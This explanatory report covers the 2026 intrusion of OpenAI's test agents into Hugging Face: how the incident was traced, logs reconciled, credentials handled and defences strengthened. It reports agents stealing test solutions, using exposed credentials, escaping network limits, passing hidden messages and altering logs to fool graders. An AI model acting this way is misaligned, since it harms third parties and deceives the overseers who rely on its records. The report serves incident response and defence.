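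Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company didn't know which model the system used. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a model that anyone can download. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI then got in touch as an ordinary customer. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, but the company's later report gives 17 July.) The two companies were in contact three days before they made the connection, and neither had an obvious reason to compare records. Hugging Face's disclosure didn't list any host names, accounts or network addresses that OpenAI could have searched for in its logs. A single host name might have been enough for OpenAI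 to make the connection, though there can be good reasons to withhold such details while an intruder is unidentified.

OpenAI found the connection while investigating a separate problem. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual requests involving identities and permissions in its research systems. According to OpenAI, the agents' activity against its own infrastructure played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. But the investigation led staff to the Organization 1 account, where they found Hugging Face credentials among the stored files. On 20 July, they contacted Hugging Face about replacing the credentials.

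Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. It also told OpenAI that it had found the host name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation.

OpenAI says only that the matching credentials made it "possible" that the two incidents were the same. This caution seems right, because anyone can use a publicly exposed token, so the same token may appear in unrelated intrusions. The host name is much stronger evidence, because it pointed to a server OpenAI ran for its own agents. The shared storage account makes a coincidence even less plausible.

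The discovery of the link to OpenAI depended on agents causing trouble inside OpenAI six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, and on OpenAI's staff reporting the credentials they found instead of just deleting them. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the host name to OpenAI without this help.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's platform logs covered only what reached its own systems. While it was stopping the intrusion, however, it managed to retrieve some of the agents' own logs from the outside sandbox. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of how it combined the two sources:

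1. The investigators matched the sandbox logs to shell commands and to answers the agents had submitted to the test.
2. They used language models, mainly one called GLM-5.2, to decode most of the material the agents had encrypted.
3. They correlated the actions with platform logs from the affected servers and from Hugging Face's API.
4. They grouped about 17,600 actions into roughly 6,280 clusters, running from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

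This is much like matching Alice's local trace to CloudTrail, except that Hugging Face, the affected party, did the matching and was lucky to get a local trace. If the agents had worked only from OpenAI's machines, Hugging Face would have had its platform logs but no local trace to match them to.

The investigators first submitted the logs to commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Anyone who plans to analyse an agent's logs with a model should test beforehand that the model will accept them.

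The figure of 17,600 covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. It is also a poor measure of the damage, since most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that every destructive request the agent sent to a cloud API was a dry run, which simulates a change without making it. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later clarified that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents were inside its infrastructure for about two and a half of them.

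The harm depends more on what the agents accessed than on how often they tried. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. They also took a range of internal credentials and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

The disclosure of 16 July already mentioned a log of more than 17,000 events, so Hugging Face had a record of nearly all the actions four days before it learned whose agents had carried them out. It would probably not have learned this sooner from a more detailed log of the same kind.

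By the time the company published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, it believed the agents had been trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. An investigator who didn't know about the test could easily have mistaken the same actions for espionage or ordinary theft.

### What OpenAI's own records contained

Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' runs, including the models' written reasoning about what to do next. In late July it let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, read them on its premises. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and that nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later. Those dates cover the whole intrusion, so the local evidence existed, but nobody at OpenAI had connected it to Hugging Face.

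OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other on the package server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the package server, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

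OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI was judging a past case it knew well. Picking out the next such case from a very large number of harmless runs would be harder.

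The transcripts are weaker evidence if a model can tamper with them. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide the cheating from automated graders. In the cases OpenAI observed, no attempt to manipulate the record of tool calls changed the logs that graders and monitors see. An operator would have less reason to trust the logs if the agent could write to its own log folder, as it can under AgentSight's default settings.

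### Notices to more than 100 organisations

After the incident, OpenAI searched its old records for other cases. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) puts the material at about 50 petabytes. The review uses roughly 7,000 Nvidia AI processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems flag possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence.

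By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents. That total isn't a count of break-ins, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't establish whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public, which only the owner can confirm. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company began with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. The use of exposed credentials is one of OpenAI's categories. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe case it has found.

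Some notices came late. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the authorities heard about it in September. By then, an organisation that relied on its provider's default log retention could have lost the relevant entries. It would then have to rely on the operator's account of what the agent did.

Evidence was still turning up in public after two months of investigation. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes how the staff of a small startup learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found web links in which agents had stored pieces of their scripts. They and other researchers decoded more than 80,000 of these scripts and notified Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI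 on 24 September.

Hugging Face replied that the scripts duplicated ones it had already found, so the larger number doesn't mean its reconstruction missed most of the activity. But it hadn't known about this list of links, which had been open to anyone for over two months and contained some of its API keys. It had revoked those keys in July. If it had waited until it found every copy, the keys would have been usable all summer.

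### What each side has to keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need to find the cause of an incident. They list three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs**, which include the prompts, the model's reasoning, its actions and the output of its tools, with times and identifiers.
- **System documentation and access**, such as the exact model version, a history of changes to the system and, in serious cases, access to the model itself so that investigators can re-run the incident.
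- **Tool information**, which covers what each tool let the agent do, what the agent tried to do with it, any errors, and how the agent gained access.

They recommend putting only the less sensitive parts in an incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask for it.

When an agent uses a credential nobody gave it, the most useful record is how it gained access. Ezell and colleagues give four examples of what to record: the tool had no access requirements, the user supplied a credential, the developer supplied one, or the agent created its own account. Developers who adopt this list should add a fifth, that the agent found a credential. OpenAI's investigators needed this information to know whom to contact.

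The framework is meant for explaining an incident after somebody has identified the agent. Hugging Face was stuck at an earlier stage, with thousands of actions and no agent to ask about. Reasoning transcripts can't help there, because the affected party doesn't know who has them. It needs details that appear in its own log and also in the operator's records:

| Detail | Where the operator has it | Where the affected party has it |
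| --- | --- | --- |
| Public ID or hash of the credential | Decrypted traffic or tool-call log | Account log or list of revoked credentials |
| Request ID | Saved replies | Provider's audit log |
| Host names and addresses | Network records | Provider's audit log and recovered files |
| Names of accounts, files and repositories the agent created | Tool-call log | Provider's audit log |

The two sides could compare hashes of their credentials instead of sending each other working ones. This works well for long random tokens, which nobody can feasibly guess from their hashes. If the service provides request IDs, they work as they did for Alice's runs, but session names don't help in a stranger's account.

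OpenAI's transcripts could show that an agent had asked for a file and received something, but only Hugging Face could establish whose file it was and what else had been accessed with the same credential. The affected party's log is therefore the decisive record of the extent of the damage, but the operator has no right to read it.

Short retention can also leave the operator without records to compare. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. A company with such an agreement has to keep its own tool-call logs, or it will have nothing to search when another organisation asks about an incident from two months ago.

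Neither the operator nor the affected party has much incentive to share information. An operator who sends a notice admits that its software entered somebody else's system, and Schneier asked in August why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion. The affected party's logs may contain customer data and secrets. Hugging Face asked the Swarm traces researchers to remove user names, repository names and some infrastructure details before they published. The two sides can avoid most of this difficulty by exchanging a short list of hashes and host names.

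### Measures that still work

**Outbound network limits** are the operator's main protection, because a found token is useless to an agent that can't reach the service it opens. These limits failed in July, when OpenAI was relying on a shared internal service that could itself reach the internet. OpenAI has since restricted outbound traffic to approved destinations and put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls that the test machines shouldn't be able to change. Most operators' agents are less capable and persistent than these, and a simple list of permitted hosts would prevent many accidents.

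A list of allowed hosts doesn't stop an agent from using someone else's credential on a service its task requires. For example, an agent that is allowed to use GitHub with its own token can also use a stranger's token there, unless a broker replaces whatever token the agent sends.

**Short-lived credentials** help if the account's owner uses them. The 14 tokens in the public dataset still worked when the agent found them, whereas one-hour tokens would most likely have expired. Expiry protects much less once an agent is inside a running system, where it can take new credentials as they appear. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours, so even a 12-hour credential could have stayed valid for most of that time.

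In at least one case, narrow permissions limited what an agent could do. An agent running GPT-5.6 obtained temporary credentials for a single Hugging Face server. The credentials let it read information about that server, but the system refused its requests for a wider inventory and for stored secrets. Other agents got much further with credentials that allowed more.

**Searching for exposed credentials** is a job for the companies that issue them. Hugging Face was well placed to find the 14 tokens first, since it had issued them and hosted the dataset that contained them. Account owners can also plant decoy credentials that give no access but raise an alert when anyone tries them. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems. A decoy can warn the account owner on the first attempt to use it, but it doesn't identify the agent's operator.

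Operators can run a similar check on their own agents with a script that compares the IDs or hashes of credentials in the local trace with those of the credentials the launcher gave the agent for that run. Any credential the launcher didn't provide belongs to somebody else or came from somewhere it shouldn't have. The operator should report it to the service that issued it, which can revoke it and can usually identify its owner.
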